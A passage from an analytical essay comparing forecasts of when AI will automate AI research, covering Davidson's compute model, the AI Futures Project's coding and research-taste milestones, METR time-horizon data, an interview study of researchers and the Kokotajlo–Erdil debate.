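Changes over time are more informative. METR's ratings of models' evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, which is hard to explain unless their judgement is improving. But two verbal ratings can't show whether it is improving as fast as coding.

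The TASTE rerun came only three months after the original, which is less than one doubling at the current pace. Even if judgement were improving as fast as other capabilities, scores might rise by only a few points in that time, and chance can move a score on 92 pairs by ten points.

Naam's comparison is the main evidence that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend. If that continued, AI performance on real research work would fall further behind performance on benchmarks every year. But four months is a short period, and employees may give a better model harder and vaguer assignments, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the model improved. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

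## How forecasts set the gap between the first and last research tasks

Any forecast of when the last research tasks will be automated needs an assumption about how AI's research judgement improves relative to its coding. In some forecasting models, a single quantity determines which tasks AI can do, while others use a separate growth rate for research judgement.

### Davidson's compute gap

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, weighted by economic value, as depending only on effective training compute. As AI takes over more tasks, it contributes more to research on algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks.

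The time between AI automating 20% of tasks and automating 100% depends mainly on how much more effective compute is needed for a system that can do all the tasks than for one that can do 20%. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a best guess of 10,000 times as much. Neither system existed in 2023, so this figure rests on indirect arguments rather than measurement. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the resulting forecast as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

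Effective compute has to grow about 21-fold a year on average to cover a factor of 10,000 in three years. At that rate, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and a million-fold gap four and a half years. The full model would give somewhat different answers, because growth speeds up as AI does more of the research.

Davidson makes a second assumption by interpolating the tasks between 20% and 100%. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. With steady growth in effective compute, the last 10% of tasks then take four and a half months of the three years. If the last 10% instead take half of the gap, people keep doing some of them for 18 months after the first 90% are automated. The gap is three years in both cases, but research speeds up much later in the second.

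Computing power and algorithms, the parts of the model whose progress researchers can measure, both improved faster than Davidson expected. With its original settings, the model predicted AI that could do all cognitive tasks in 2040. With newer data, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Researchers still have to guess the size of the gap, since the new data only show how fast AI is crossing it.

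### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its model gives AI two skills, coding and "research taste". Research taste covers setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, and is close to what other researchers call research judgement. The model's main research milestones are the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

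A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. An AI that is fast and cheap could reach either milestone while people are still better at a few tasks. The gap between the two milestones may therefore be shorter than the full automation window, which ends only when AI can do the last task.

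METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't distinguish research taste from software engineering, so it can't be used to estimate how far one lags behind the other. METR therefore uses it to forecast when automation arrives, but not how quickly AI improves afterwards.

### When AI automates coding

The AI Futures Project originally forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, adjusting for growth in computing power and for AI's contribution to research. METR measures the horizons, but forecasters have to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are 10.2 doublings apart, which would take about three and a half years at four months per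 doubling.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, a judgement made after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Kokotajlo also shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mostly in response to new measurements. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

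The forecast is even more sensitive to whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The AI Futures Project assumes it is, because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite. When Kokotajlo replaced this assumption with steady doubling in December 2025, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. METR found that changing the parameter for this effect could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

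Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles every D months, so the Automated Coder arrives after

D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

months, where U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Starting from there, the same calculation takes 44 months and leads to 2030.

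The AI Futures Project's full model also has a "shape" parameter for how much coding tasks differ in difficulty. This parameter determines whether AI masters the tasks nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of hard ones. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off slightly above 100%, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach the last task.

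The forecast depends heavily on how far above 100% the curve levels off. Suppose two equally steep curves level off at 105% and 100.1%. The second needs 16% more progress than the first to go from half of tasks to 90%, but about four times as much to go from 90% to all of them. Data from the period when AI can do 50% to 90% of coding tasks would hardly distinguish the two curves, so the forecast date of the last coding task depends on an assumed ceiling that can barely be tested on earlier tasks.

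### How fast research taste improves

The time from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. The forecasters express this rate of improvement in standard deviations of human researchers' taste per year of progress at the 2025 pace.

The table shows how much this rate matters, assuming that AI has the taste of a median researcher when coding is automated and that the best researcher's taste is three standard deviations better.

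| Improvement in taste per year of progress | Forecaster | Gap at the 2025 pace | Gap at 1.7 times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Kokotajlo | 12 months | 7 months |
| 2.7 | Halstead | 13 months | 8 months |
| 2.3 | Lifland | 16 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | ronbodkin, for the part that is hard to check | 72 months | 42 months |

If AI starts one standard deviation lower, every gap between automating the first and last research tasks grows by a third. The AI Futures Project's three forecasters therefore disagree by a few months about the size of the gap, while ronbodkin's assumption adds years to it.

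The project first estimated the rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. In August 2026, Lifland raised it from 2.1 to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Brendan Halstead reports that, in preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. This evidence is more direct than the other measures, but it doesn't cover choices whose results are hard to check.

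ronbodkin tested what happens if AI improves more slowly at those choices. With a rate of 3 for both kinds of taste, the model predicted AI better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task in June 2027. With a rate of 0.5 for the kind that is hard to supervise, the date moved to February 2029. One unmeasured assumption accounts for all 20 months. The delay is shorter than the table might suggest because the model's other gains still accelerate research.

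The AI Futures Project's model treats coding and taste as separate abilities but includes a correlation between how fast they improve. Simulations in which coding is automated early therefore tend to have a short second stage. Halstead also reasons from one skill to the other, taking the P-Zero results as evidence that human-level coding is nearer. This inference assumes that the two skills are related.

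In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and the forecast gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The two medians are about 13 months apart, though the median gap within individual simulations could differ. Lifland's December 2025 simulations allowed for much longer gaps. Only 43% of them went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, though the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before superintelligence. Lifland raised the figure to 60% after considering what the model omitted, such as automated chip design and production.

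In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At those rates, the scenario's year would become about 18 or 16 months, assuming that progress in research judgement is slower by the same proportion as progress in the quantities they could measure.

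### The November 2026 forecasts

Three months after the August update, the group moved its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods, and all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if AI companies don't deliberately slow down.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
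| Extend self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson | 2027, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

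The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. This implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.9 × 0.8), the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation with METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, gives only 1.3.

AI's share of the acceleration may be lower than the guessed 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments probably drove some of it. If AI caused half of the acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.45. Tadepalli adds that the assessment covers only AI research, so it can't show how soon AI will master other fields, where collecting data may be slower.

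Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. In the last row of the table, Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulations in which it happened. This is reasonable if the 1.7 is correct, but a forecaster who trusted the model should have doubted that figure. Suppose an assessment always detected a real speed-up of this size and wrongly reported one in only 5% of cases where there was none. Starting from a 4% chance, a reported speed-up would still be more likely false than true.

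Lifland and colleagues conclude instead that the model was wrong, and discuss possible reasons without settling on one. In the median simulation they kept, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That estimate, which the model calculated from the pace of progress, fits P-Zero's preliminary results better than it fits the poor scores on *TASTE*, where AI models had to choose between research proposals.

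The methods that point to 2027 share inputs, so they are not separate reasons to expect that year. The first and last rows both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the third uses Anthropic's own data. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new predictions by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as another response to METR's assessment. The forecasts' agreement is therefore not independent evidence that their shared inputs are right. If the 1.7 is too high, every forecast that uses it is too early.

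The loss of information can be large. If n forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones.

A similar problem affected the August update. Its three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo called the three answers independent and became somewhat more confident. The methods use different measurements, but one person guessed the remaining parameters for all three, and they all rely on the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

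### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25, in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, how organisations would respond, and risks and governance.

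Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. One thought that a model that was very good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". This view is close to a single-factor account, since it implies that such a model would need little further improvement to do the rest of research.

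But 15 participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. These participants expect a lag, but the study doesn't estimate how long it would last.

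Participants in four interviews discussed time horizons as a way to track progress from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. One participant guessed that reaching 40 hours would take another five doublings, which implies a starting point of an hour and a quarter. By May 2026, METR's horizon had doubled more than three and a half times from that starting point, but on software tasks rather than research projects.

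In 22 interviews, participants named milestones that would show AI was close to automating research or would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, with examples such as writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Demonstrations such as a new algorithm or a model trained without human help came up five times, and large productivity gains, such as making researchers ten times as productive, came up three times. Most of these milestones would show progress in carrying out research, and AI could reach several of them while people still chose every project.

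The study is good evidence of the reasons researchers give but weak evidence of how common their views are, because the sample was not random and only one in seven of those invited took part. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but Field and colleagues also heard that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

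### Ege Erdil's case for late tasks

The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, are further apart than any within the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between them on November 27, titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

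Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up its own research. In a software-only singularity, AI systems find ever more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, so that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He also expects remaining weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. On that view, even tasks that are much harder than others wouldn't stay out of AI's reach for long.

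Erdil's median is 2040, but the forecast is uneven across the years before then. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. If that explosion would also bring full automation, the forecast gives about ten percentage points to each of the next two years and fewer than three to each year from 2029 to 2040. It therefore combines a fairly small chance of a very short window with a larger chance of a long one.

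In an earlier discussion with a colleague, Matthew Barnett, Erdil explained why he expected some tasks to be automated late. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists AI's slow progress in agency, common sense and routine physical tasks among his reasons. These are examples of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Erdil also used evolution to argue that some of these abilities may be more complex than specialised skills such as mathematics.

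Erdil's dates have changed a lot since then. The summary gives a median of around 2055 to 2060 for the US economy to grow by more than 5% a year, probably because of widespread AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil once said that "literally everything" people can do remotely would be automated in about 30 years. These milestones aren't exactly the same as the one in November, but they suggest that Erdil now expects the hard tasks to be automated much sooner.

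Full automation also covers far more than AI research. Researchers do most of their work on computers, so AI could automate that work long before it could do every physical job. A median forecast of 2040 for full automation is therefore compatible with a much earlier date for research. But a long research project needs agency and common sense, and if these are as hard for AI as Erdil argued, they could delay the last research tasks too.
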